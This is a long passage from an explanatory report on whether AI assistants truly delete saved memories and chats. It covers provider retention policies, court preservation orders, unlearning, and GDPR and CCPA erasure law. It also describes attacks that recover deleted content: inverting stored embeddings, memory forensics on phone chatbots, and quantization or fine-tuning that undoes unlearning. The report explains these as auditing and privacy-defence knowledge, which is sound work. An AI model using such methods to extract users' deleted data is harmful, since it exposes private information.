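| Delete by lineage | Nothing remains that the model wrote with the record in view | The log is complete | Harmless replies and summaries go too |
| Rebuild from what remains | The new state matches one that never received the record | Later inputs would have been the same, and the model's output is repeatable | Takes computing time and requires the old inputs |
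| Block rewriting | The same message or text can't return | The block list survives and recognizes it | Removes nothing that is already stored |
| Keep no long-term memory | Later chats can't use the fact through memory | The software really saves nothing | Users have to repeat themselves |

The options work best together. A sensible default would be to delete by lineage, regenerate the affected summaries from the surviving messages, and block the deleted messages from returning. In tests by Saleh and colleagues, deletion by lineage worked when the records were complete, but the write filter alone did not work. Replaying the session is worth adding when an assistant is in the middle of a task. For a subject that a user doesn't want to risk having remembered, such as a legal dispute, saving nothing is simpler and easier to check than any of these options.

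A provider with years of existing summaries has a harder choice, because nobody can reconstruct a log that the software never kept. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* treats the reliability of links between facts and sources as an open question even where those links exist. The provider could discard the old summaries and write new ones, with a log, from the chats that users have kept. This would take computing time once, but the provider would not have to guess which sentence came from which chat.

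### The lineage record is data about the user

A log that makes deletion possible also reveals information about the user. Linera hides the contents of deleted items, but the links between items, their sizes and their dates stay readable. An intruder could see that a user deleted one message in March and that 40 later notes had depended on it, which suggests that the message mattered. LEDGER's tombstones omit the value but belong to a named slot. A name like "payments-service/database" gives away little, but in a personal assistant, a slot called "user/HIV medication" would reveal nearly everything, and LEDGER's reply that the information was "deleted at the user's request" would confirm it. The fingerprints in Saleh and colleagues' filter aren't readable, but anyone who obtained the secret key could test guesses against them, which is practical for a birth date or a common diagnosis.

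Developers can reduce this risk by using random identifiers in the log and keeping topic names out of it. DeLLM removes deleted messages from its log as well as its database, so that it doesn't keep a record of what was deleted. A block list has to be kept longer, at least until the provider has overwritten every backup that could restore the message. The provider can then delete the list, and should set a date for this in advance so that users don't have to request it.

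## Finding the copies that memory settings do not reach

Memory settings control only the memory store. A provider can use its lineage records to delete every summary that drew on a message and still have the message in server logs, backups, or chat samples that human reviewers read. A court can also forbid the company to delete anything. Most of these other copies never influence an answer, so tests with canaries would miss them. An auditor has to look for them in the provider's documents and records.

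### An inventory for ChatGPT

The table lists ten places to check, with the retention periods OpenAI gives on its memory page and in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. "No figure" means neither page gives a separate period, so an auditor should ask for one.

| Place | What may remain | How long | Can the user see it? | Can it affect an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Records of deleted saved memories | Up to 30 days | No | Not by design; OpenAI keeps them for safety and debugging |
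| Backups | Older copies of stored data | Up to 30 extra days, a figure given only for Library files in Enterprise workspaces | No | Only if OpenAI restores one |
| Search indexes and embeddings | Entries that represent deleted text | No figure | No | Yes, if a search still reads them |
| Safety and abuse records | Chats or details that bear on a risk | As long as security or the law requires | No | Yes, in rare, high-risk situations |
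| Human-review samples | Chats that a reviewer has read | No figure | No | Only through later training |
| Feedback | A rating and the conversation around it | No figure | No | Only through later training |
| Connected apps | The original email or file, and extracts in chats | Until the user deletes both | Yes | Yes |
| Shared links | The shared page, and copies that readers made | No figure | The link, but not readers' copies | Only if someone puts the text into a chat again |
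| The user's device | Screenshots and downloads | Until the user deletes them | Yes | Only if someone uploads them again |
| Trained models | Whatever the model learned from the chat | As long as the model exists | No | Yes, in principle in anyone's chat |

Copies from connected apps are the easiest to miss. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading new mail, but OpenAI explains that data from emails it has already used stays in the chats, so the user has to delete those too. A letter uploaded in a chat may also be saved separately in the Library, where it remains after the user deletes the chat. A file uploaded as reference material for a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, stays until someone deletes that GPT.

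An assistant can also pass remembered facts to other services. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to improve its web searches. If it searches for "restaurants safe for penicillin allergy", the search provider may log the query, and deleting the memory afterwards would not remove the allergy from that log.

Gemini spreads information more widely because Google runs many of the connected services. Deleting Gemini activity does not delete what YouTube or Wallet saved, and outside services follow their own policies. Google also warns about apps that other people build with Canvas, a Gemini feature, because the creators can see what users enter and store it anywhere.

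### Safety uses that survive the off switch

OpenAI's safety records are the only hidden copy in the inventory that OpenAI says can change an answer while memory is off. The company makes "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", and users can't prevent these by turning memory off or using an unpersonalized temporary chat.

If someone describes wanting to die and the next day asks how many tablets of a drug are dangerous, few people would want the assistant to answer as if it had not seen the first message. Letting a user in crisis switch off that protection might do serious harm. But a user who turns memory off probably expects past conversations to have no influence at all, and OpenAI's memory page does not specify which situations count as high-risk, where the context comes from, or how long OpenAI keeps it. An auditor should ask about all three, and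 whether deleting a chat also removes any safety context taken from it.

Safety records at other companies can last much longer than the chat. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A score contains none of the user's words, but it could still show, years after the text is gone, that software judged the chat to be dangerous, perhaps wrongly.

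### One deleted chat, day by day

Suppose a user with a personal ChatGPT account mentioned a penicillin allergy on 1 September 2026, and ChatGPT saved a memory from that chat. The user deleted the chat a month later and only then noticed the memory.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI stores the chat and the separate saved memory. |
| 1 October | The user deletes the chat. It leaves the history at once, but the memory can still shape answers. |
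| 5 October | The user deletes the saved memory and switches off "Reference chat history". |
| 31 October | The 30-day period for permanently deleting the chat ends. |
| 4 November | The 30-day periods end for the log of the deleted memory and for what ChatGPT had drawn from past chats. |
| 30 November | Backups of the chat would expire, if OpenAI kept them for the same 30 extra days as Enterprise Library files. |
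| No fixed date | OpenAI may still have a copy that it needs for security or legal reasons, or one that it had already separated from the account. |

The last row is important because OpenAI exempts a chat from the 30-day rule if the company has already "de-identified" the text and disassociated it from the account. OpenAI may then have no practical way to match the copy to a deletion request. De-identifying text is also harder than removing an account name, because people type their own names, employers and illnesses into the conversation.

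### Retention at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic promises the same 30 days for an ordinary deleted chat, but both it and Google keep some categories for years.

| Copy | Anthropic, for Claude | Google, for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A chat the user keeps | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| A chat with saving switched off | No equivalent setting for ordinary chats | 72 hours |
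| A temporary chat | Anthropic does not train on it | 72 hours, and Google does not train on it |
| A chat that a human reviewed | No separate figure | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |
| Feedback and the related chat | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| A copy for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | The settings do not stop Google from making anonymized data out of chats |

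Google's three-year rule is the clearest exception to deletion in these documents. A chat from September 2026 that a reviewer read that month could remain until September 2029, whatever the user did. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it advises people not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Turning off "Keep Activity", the setting that saves chats, stops future chats from going to reviewers who work on improving the product but does not stop safety reviews.

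If a user with Keep Activity off reports a bad answer, Google still collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats with the report, including uploads and content from connected apps. Someone who complained about a restaurant suggestion could also send Google a medical question from the same morning. Testers should never press a feedback button in an account that holds canaries.

Google's general retention policy, which covers all its products, has long allowed about two months for removing deleted data and up to six months for encrypted backups. That is much slower than 30 days, but the policy does at least include a figure for backups.

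Microsoft's retention terms depend on the type of account. Besides the 30-day period for Copilot's inferences, Microsoft 365 lets an employer apply a retention policy or legal hold that preserves prompts and answers after the employee deletes them. Anyone testing a work account therefore needs to know the employer's policy as well as Microsoft's. For personal accounts, Microsoft's privacy FAQ in 2025 listed 18 months as the default storage period for conversations. Testers should check that figure again before relying on it.

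On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, to help detect misuse (Anthropic, 2026). This removed zero data retention, an option many companies relied on, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had reversed the change for eligible enterprise customers. A new system will keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero" covers logs, metadata and safety signals as well as the text, which is a good question because the data will still exist in the customer's hands.

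### When a court suspended deletion

In 2025, a lawsuit suspended the 30-day deletion schedule for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its chat logs as evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to either.

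In *Order*, issued on 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". She expressly included data that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request or to comply with privacy laws. OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and customers of the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, for whom OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve.

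OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving the logs of accounts connected with 89 listed website domains, wherever those users are.

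If someone in Ohio with a free account deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would have erased it by 1 July under the ordinary rule. Instead, OpenAI moved it to the separate store and still had to preserve it after the order ended. If the same person had lived in France, OpenAI would have had to keep the chat only until the duty ended. In either country, a chat deleted in October 2025 would have followed the ordinary rule unless the account was connected with one of the listed domains.

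In October 2025, OpenAI said the remaining store held limited user data from April to September 2025. The data starts before the 13 May order, presumably because chats that users deleted in late April were still awaiting permanent deletion on that date. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the store, that it could use the data only to meet legal obligations, and that it would not hand the data to the Times or the court "at this time". If that is accurate, the stored chats could not have affected ChatGPT's answers. Someone testing ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 could therefore have found no deleted canaries in its answers while OpenAI still held all of them.

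In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* says they accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs. This is the opposite of a privacy complaint, which would object to OpenAI keeping the logs. The motion alone does not establish that the accusation is true. The case was still open in November, when the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

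The publishers also allege that before the lawsuit OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations for internal use, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If they are right, the exception for de-identified chats could cover a very large collection. However, the report is second-hand and does not show whether the database contained chats that users had deleted.

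An auditor should record the date of each deletion, the type of account and the country, and ask the provider whether any legal hold applies. OpenAI's instructions for deleting chats still include a note that "recent legal developments" may affect retention.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a harmless row of numbers, and a developer might be tempted to leave it in a search index after deleting the text. But the numbers carry much of the text's meaning, and often enough detail to rebuild the words. Suppose φ is the program that turns text into embeddings, and *e* is an embedding that survived deletion. An attacker looks for the text *x* whose own embedding comes closest to it:

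x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e),

where cos measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. Nobody could try every possible text, so the attacker trains a model to make a first guess. The attacker then embeds the guess, compares the result with *e*, and has the model revise the wording to reduce the difference. A few dozen rounds can be enough.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly. That is roughly two dozen words, about the length of a typical saved memory. Longer passages are harder to recover because an embedding of the same size has to represent more text.

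That attack requires access to the program that made the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) weakened this requirement. It found that different embedding programs arrange texts in similar patterns, and used this to translate embeddings from an unknown program into the format of a known one, without needing any text embedded by both. For the most favorable pairs of programs, attempts to reconstruct company emails from the translated embeddings revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails. This is much less than recovering the exact text, but it can still expose private facts, such as that an email concerned a cancer diagnosis.

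These attacks need a copy of the index, so they matter in a break-in, a court order or a case of employee dishonesty, but hardly at all when someone is just typing questions into a chat. An auditor with access should treat each embedding as a derived copy of the text. After a deletion, they should look in the index for the deleted record's identifier, then check that the software has erased the entry from storage as well as from search results.

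### A deleted chat on a phone

The user's own device can hold copies too. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, ChatGPT's Mac app stores uploaded files in the cloud and not on the computer. What remains on the computer is therefore mostly what the user saved there. For privacy, people often choose assistants that run entirely on a phone, because no provider receives the conversation, but the model then processes all its text in the phone's working memory.

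Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues at Georgia Tech built a forensic tool, ORISA, to recover such conversations. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* describes their tests of it on ten Android apps with three small models. The press covered the tool in October 2026, but Xu's publication list dates the paper to a security conference in May.

In the best-known demonstration, researchers gave an app called ChatterUI 100 invented facts about a project. Its model could process only 256 tokens at a time, so by the end it could access just 14 of the facts. The researchers deleted the conversation in the app, then copied the app's working memory. The copy still contained the conversation's tokens and the cache of values the model had computed while reading them, because the app had stopped using this data but had not overwritten it. When the researchers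 loaded both into a new session that could process more text and asked for a list of the project notes, the model recalled 26 of the facts correctly.

ORISA recovered more from a deleted chat than the chatbot could use before the deletion. Across 60 sessions, it recovered an average of 46 facts, compared with 27 that the chatbot could still use. It recovered all the text the chatbot could use at the moment of deletion and about 38% of the text it could no longer use, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives slightly different percentages).

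Xu and colleagues argue that investigators can treat the revived session's answers as credible evidence because it behaves just as the original would have. In a separate test of 450 questions, the original and revived sessions did make the same numbers of mistakes. But 150 of those questions asked about facts that nobody had supplied, and both sessions invented an answer to 26 of them, so matching the original does not make the revived session's answers reliable. The recovered word fragments are much better evidence because software can turn them directly back into the text of the conversation.

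The attack needs forensic access to the phone while the app is still running. The researchers worked on a phone with Android's usual restrictions removed, and they expect police to use specialist tools. Restarting the phone would normally clear its working memory, but they did not test this as a defense. ORISA also reveals nothing about chats on a provider's servers (Keverenge, 2026, *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*). For ChatGPT or Claude, deleting a chat from the app's screen and storage may still leave it in the app's working memory.

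### After a chat has trained a model

Training is the hardest use to reverse, because the model does not store the chat as a record that anyone could find and remove. It consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. In a simplified form, each training step changes the weights *w* using a batch of *B* texts:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, w(t)).

The last term measures how the weights would have to change to predict each text *xᵢ* better, and η sets the size of the step. If one of those texts is a chat about penicillin, it changes many weights very slightly. Deleting the chat later removes *xᵢ* from the company's storage but leaves those changes in place. Engineers can't simply subtract them, because every later step started from weights that the chat had already changed.

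For most chats the consequences are small, because a fact that appears once among billions of texts will usually leave nothing that anyone could extract. A model is more likely to repeat text that appeared many times in its training data. If a model did learn the canary "Tamsel Orrick", it could produce the name in anyone's account, so a tester should check the never-exposed accounts after the provider releases a new model. Finding the name there would be strong evidence of training on the tester's chats, as long as nobody had published it, but its absence would be only weak evidence against it.

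Opting out works mainly on the future, and the details differ:

- **OpenAI** may train on chats and on remembered information while "Improve the model for everyone" is on. OpenAI does not train on business, education or healthcare workspaces by default. A saved temporary chat follows the account's training setting.
- **Anthropic** stops using both old and new chats for future training once the user switches the setting off. It likewise leaves deleted chats out of future training. Neither step affects a training run that has already started or a model that Anthropic has already trained.
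- **Google** does not train on future chats once Keep Activity is off, provided that the user sends no feedback. Chats from before then need separate deletion, which does not reach the ones that human reviewers have read.

Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) required Claude users to choose a training setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, and applied the new terms to new or resumed chats. Someone who allowed training and then added one line to an old conversation about an illness would have brought that conversation under the five-year terms. Anthropic does not explain whether deleting such a chat also removes the de-identified copy, so an auditor should ask.

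### Checking that a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The sure way is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but doing this for each request is far too expensive for a large commercial model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that adjust the trained model's weights until it stops producing the unwanted information. Work from 2025 suggests that these methods often hide information that the model still contains.

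*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) showed that routine compression, without any attack, can restore knowledge a model had supposedly unlearned. Companies often compress models by rounding each weight to one of a few possible values. The paper tested this on models that had been trained to forget copyrighted text or news. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, about 21% of the targeted knowledge remained before compression and 83% after rounding to four bits. Unlearning had probably changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights. A tester who checked only the uncompressed model would have missed that the deletion failed in the version customers used.

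Further training can have the same effect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that no more than 16 steps of additional training could undo leading unlearning methods. Relearning information that the model had really lost would normally take longer. *Leak@k* found that sampling many answers to the same question can also reveal leaks.

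These tests can prove that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded, because a different question or one more training step might bring the information out. Most also need access to the model's weights, which outside testers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do not have. The tests concern books, news and dangerous technical knowledge, which typically appear many times in training data. A single remark in a chat might leave less behind or be harder to measure.

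Even with full access to a model's weights, an auditor could not tell from them alone whether a particular chat was used in training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) showed that training with a given piece of data and training without it can lead to practically the same weights. The auditor therefore has to check which chats went into each training run, when the company fixed that list, and whether the user deleted the chat before or after that. If the chat was already on the list, an honest provider would tell a user who asks for deletion that the chat will stay out of the next model, but that the current one will keep whatever it learned until the provider retires that model.

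## Judging a provider's proof and the law behind it

To find out whether a deleted chat went into a training run, an auditor has to rely on lists that the provider wrote. Most evidence of deletion has the same weakness. Anyone with access to a database can check that a record is missing from it, but confirming that no other copy exists would require searching every place a copy could be, and the provider writes the list of those places. A convincing proof has to show that each known copy was deleted and that the list is complete. Most of the evidence below concerns only the deletion.

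### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it proves | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation message | The software displayed a message. | The deletion may have failed, or covered one copy of several. |
| Data export | The provider still has whatever the export contains. | A missing fact may be in a store that the export leaves out. |
| Deletion log | Software recorded that it deleted a particular item at a particular time. | The log may omit whole stores, or record a command that failed. |
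| Independent audit report | An outsider examined certain systems over a certain period. | Assistant memory may be outside the audit's scope. |
| Destruction of an encryption key | Nobody can read data that only that key unlocks. | Other copies may be unencrypted or use another key. |
| Signed statement from secure hardware | A genuine chip was running a particular program. | Copies may exist outside the chip's protected area. |
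| Test access for outsiders | The product passed or failed the outsiders' own tests. | The test version may differ from the one customers use. |

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is a well-documented example of a misleading confirmation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), when a user chose "delete recording", the play button and the written text both disappeared, just as they would have after a complete deletion. But until mid-2019, Amazon deleted only the audio and kept using the transcript to improve Alexa.

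A fact's presence in a data export is good evidence that the provider still has it, but its absence is poor evidence of deletion, because an export can omit stored data. ChatGPT's export, for instance, reportedly no longer includes saved memories. Requesting one export before the deletion and another after the stated period helps. If the fact was missing from the first, its absence from the second doesn't show that it was deleted.

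A provider can make a deletion log hard to alter by linking its entries. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a fingerprint *hᵢ*, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so if an outsider receives the latest fingerprint each month, the provider can't rewrite earlier months without the outsider noticing. But the chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The complaint against Amazon describes such a mistaken internal record. Amazon found in February 2018 that it was keeping location data that users had asked it to delete, treated the fault as fixed that October, and discovered the following April that it was not. A useful log would therefore record both the command to delete an item and a later search for that item.

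The scope of an audit report matters most. SOC 2 reports, one common kind, are either Type 1, which assesses the design of a company's controls on one date, or Type 2, which also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Neither type necessarily covers the software that writes memory summaries. The sample also matters, because if an auditor checks 25 randomly chosen deletions and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 11%, by the same calculation that testers use for canaries. Certificates for general management standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 are even weaker evidence about a particular deletion, because they concern how a company organizes its security.

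A provider can destroy an encryption key for one user only if nobody else's data depends on it. A certificate that a key no longer exists is of little use without a record of what the key encrypted and whether anyone had backed up the key. The certificate also doesn't help if the assistant had already copied the user's information into a note under another key, as happened with most of the planted secrets in the tests by Ameur and colleagues.

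Secure hardware can also help outsiders check whether the provider is running the program it describes. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program in its protected area and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider compares this fingerprint with that of the published code. If they match, and the published code deletes what it should, the outsider has strong evidence that the program in the chip does too. But the provider might have copied a user's message before it reached the chip, or might later restore an old encrypted database that still contains a deleted fact. The program needs a separate safeguard, such as a counter that can't run backwards, to detect an outdated database.

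Test access is the only item on the list that lets outsiders choose what to look for. It is most convincing when the provider supplies many ordinary accounts on the version customers use, and the testers also run a few accounts the provider doesn't know about.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, which ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject* reproduces, gives people a right to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The right applies only on certain grounds. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators, lists six:

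- the organization no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and there is no other legal basis;
- the person successfully objects to the use, or objects to direct marketing;
- the use was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Someone who deletes a saved memory has a strong argument under the first ground, because the provider kept the memory to personalize answers and the person no longer wants that. The law protects personal data whatever its source, so the argument also applies to a profile that the software inferred.

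A user who wants a legal answer as well as a technical one can send the provider a written request for erasure. Under Article 12, the provider has one month to respond, or up to three if it explains the delay. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the user that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. The request should say "erase", because the EDPB found that some organizations closed people's accounts, kept the data and thought they had complied.

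Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to information about why it is processed, who receives it and how long it is stored. This right is broader than an export button, which returns only what its designers chose to include. A request could list saved memories, summaries, inferences and safety records separately, so that the provider would have to supply each one, refuse to supply it or deny having it.

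Article 25 requires data protection by design, so an organization must build suitable safeguards into a system from the start. What counts as suitable depends on the available technology, the cost and the risk, and the article does not mention lineage records. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, applied the principle to AI agents in February 2026. It expects an agent's memory and activity logs to be designed so that they can technically handle access and erasure requests. Its suggested measures include searchable memory, fixed retention periods, separate memory for different users, and records that trace data from source to use. That comes close to asking for lineage records, but the guidance is for organizations that deploy agents and is not a court ruling. In a footnote, the AEPD also distinguishes switching off memory storage, which is a real control, from prompting the agent to disregard what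 it has stored, which is only suppression.

The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the Council wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data and still had to negotiate the final text. Readers who look up the articles may want to check which version they have. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), for example, is a convenient copy, but it includes the proposed amendments in blue.

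Testers should follow the Commission's proposal to let organizations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the reform would weaken workers' data rights. The paper gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights at work. Someone checking a deletion clearly has a data protection purpose, but a provider might dispute that if a researcher sends a hundred requests.

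### What American law requires

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right to have a business delete personal information "which the business has collected from the consumer". Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to profile someone. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, conclude that a system's inferences about a user can be as regulated as what the user said. They also argue that saved memory usually sits in identifiable, searchable storage, so the usual duties of access, correction and deletion can apply to it much as they do to any customer database.

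Under these two provisions, a user may have the right to see information but not to have it deleted. Suppose a user mentions hives and antibiotics, and the assistant notes a probable penicillin allergy. The note is personal information, and a 2022 opinion by California's attorney general supports the user's right to see such inferences. But the business produced the note itself, so it could argue that it did not collect the note "from" the user and need not delete it. The user could reply that the note only restates what they typed. That argument is strong for a paraphrase but weaker for a guess about personality based on two years of chats. Europe's wording leaves less room for this dispute.

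California's central deletion platform, which Jarin and colleagues mention, doesn't fill the gap because it sends requests to data brokers, not to companies that people deal with directly.

Adults in the United States have no general federal right to deletion, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". As the complaint against Amazon sets out, a company deceives people if it misrepresents or omits a material fact. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A provider that promises complete deletion and keeps a copy could be accused of deception. One that promises very little is harder to accuse, which gives companies a reason to write vague help pages.

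### When a provider may keep the data

Both the GDPR and the CCPA let a provider refuse some deletions, but their exceptions differ.

| Reason for keeping data | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties and claims | Covers duties under EU or national law, and legal claims | Covers legal obligations |
| Free expression | Covered | Covered |
| Research | Covers research, statistics and public archives, if erasure would seriously harm that work | Covers some public research, if the person gave informed consent |
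| Public health | Covered | No separate exception |
| Security | No separate exception; the provider has to justify a continuing need | Covered, as far as necessary and proportionate |
| Repairing faults | No separate exception | Covered |
| Other internal uses | No exception | Covers uses that match what the person would expect |
| Backups | No exception | The business may wait until it restores or uses the backup |

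California's exception for internal uses that users expect makes research on users' beliefs legally relevant. A provider could argue that people expect an assistant to learn from old chats, but it would be hard to argue this about a memory someone had just deleted.

The EDPB accepts that altering backups may be unwise, since organizations rely on intact copies after an attack. It expects organizations to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to a restored system, as far as possible. It has not yet explained what "without undue delay" means for a backup. A provider can give useful evidence by restoring an old backup in front of an auditor and showing that the deleted memories don't return.

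An exception to deletion covers only the data and purposes that require it. A court order like the one that suspended ChatGPT deletions in 2025 may justify keeping a chat in a locked store, but not using it to personalize answers. The EDPB found that some organizations applied exceptions automatically, did not document their reasons, or did not keep the retained data separate. An auditor should ask for the written reason for the exception, its expiry date, and the names of the teams with access to the store.

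Some providers also keep text after removing the link to a person. If nobody can identify the person, the GDPR no longer applies to the text. The EDPB found that some organizations had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as deletion. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) reports that the board has since issued draft guidance on anonymization. Calling text "de-identified" does not prove that the user is untraceable unless the provider shows how it tested its method.

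The law gives little practical help with trained models. Draft guidance from the UK's regulator, which Jarin and colleagues quote, says erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. Since 2025, the CCPA has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, but this provision doesn't specify how a company should remove it.

### How the Alexa case ended

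According to an AP story in The Western Journal, Consumer Reports tested a children's version of Amazon's Echo speaker in 2019 and found that it kept facts after they were deleted, including a birth date and the color of a dog. Consumer Reports' researchers could delete data from the regular version. Child advocates filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and that July the agency sent Amazon its first formal demand for information.

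The government alleged much that an outside test could not have shown. It said that, besides the transcripts, Amazon had kept location data in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach, and that employees regularly used this data to improve Alexa. It also said that Amazon kept finding new deletion errors until early 2022, and that for about a year 30,000 employees had access to voice recordings, though roughly half had no business need for it.

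Amazon settled in 2023, so the allegations never went to trial. Amazon neither admitted nor denied them in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon said publicly that it had worked with the FTC on children's privacy before the launch and that parents could easily delete recordings and transcripts. The court entered the order and Amazon had to pay $25 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*), about 35 minutes of sales at the annual revenue given in the complaint.

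The other terms matter more for assistants. The order permanently bars Amazon from misrepresenting how it keeps or deletes Alexa's voice and location data, and requires it to delete that data on request. The FTC announced that Amazon could not use such data to train its algorithms, but the text of the order is narrower. It stops Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve products after the deletion, but lets it keep using products it had already built, including models. The case is therefore not proof that regulators make companies remove deleted data from trained models. The order also requires a privacy program for 20 years, until 2043, but only for location data.

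### What Europe's joint review found

Throughout 2025, thirty-two European regulators examined how organizations handle erasure. They contacted 7,943 organizations and received 764 replies. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average". Seventeen found missing, incomplete or outdated procedures, and half of the regulators were concerned about backups. Most of the organizations that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

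The review shows how often ordinary organizations lack basics such as a map of where personal data is. One organization thought that an erasure request did not cover personal data in emails. The review is limited evidence about any particular AI company, because more than half the replies came from public bodies, many organizations answered voluntarily, and the EDPB did not rate assistants separately.

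Only nine regulators conducted formal investigations, and some were still open when the board adopted its report in February 2026. France's regulator inspected six organizations on site, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026). The regulator found that they generally honored deletion requests but had persistent problems with procedures and with informing people.

Regulators have so far offered mostly advice on AI assistants specifically. Pliauškaitė describes the Spanish text as the first guidance this detailed on AI agents from a European data protection authority, following a shorter commentary from the UK's regulator a month earlier. Neither document carries a penalty of its own, though a regulator could use the same reasoning in a GDPR case.

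### Who is in a position to check

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can miss | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, through access requests | The data and explanations that the provider supplies | Stores that the provider overlooks or withholds | A response by a legal deadline |
| Researchers, through test accounts | Facts that come back in answers | Copies that never affect an answer | Nothing directly |
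| Auditors under contract | Systems and records within the agreed scope | Everything outside it | What the contract allows |
| Regulators | Documents, premises and equipment | Stores they don't know to ask about | Evidence, changes and fines |

The government said in its complaint that Alexa users had "no way of determining" whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests. Access requests help, but the company under suspicion still prepares the answer. Researchers avoid that problem but face others. The audit by Jarin and colleagues took about 400 hours of data collection for only two invented people, on websites designed to detect and block automated visitors. Later changes to the products may make its results out of date. A provider's terms may also forbid the automated use or multiple accounts that a proper test requires, so researchers risk losing their accounts during a 30-day wait.

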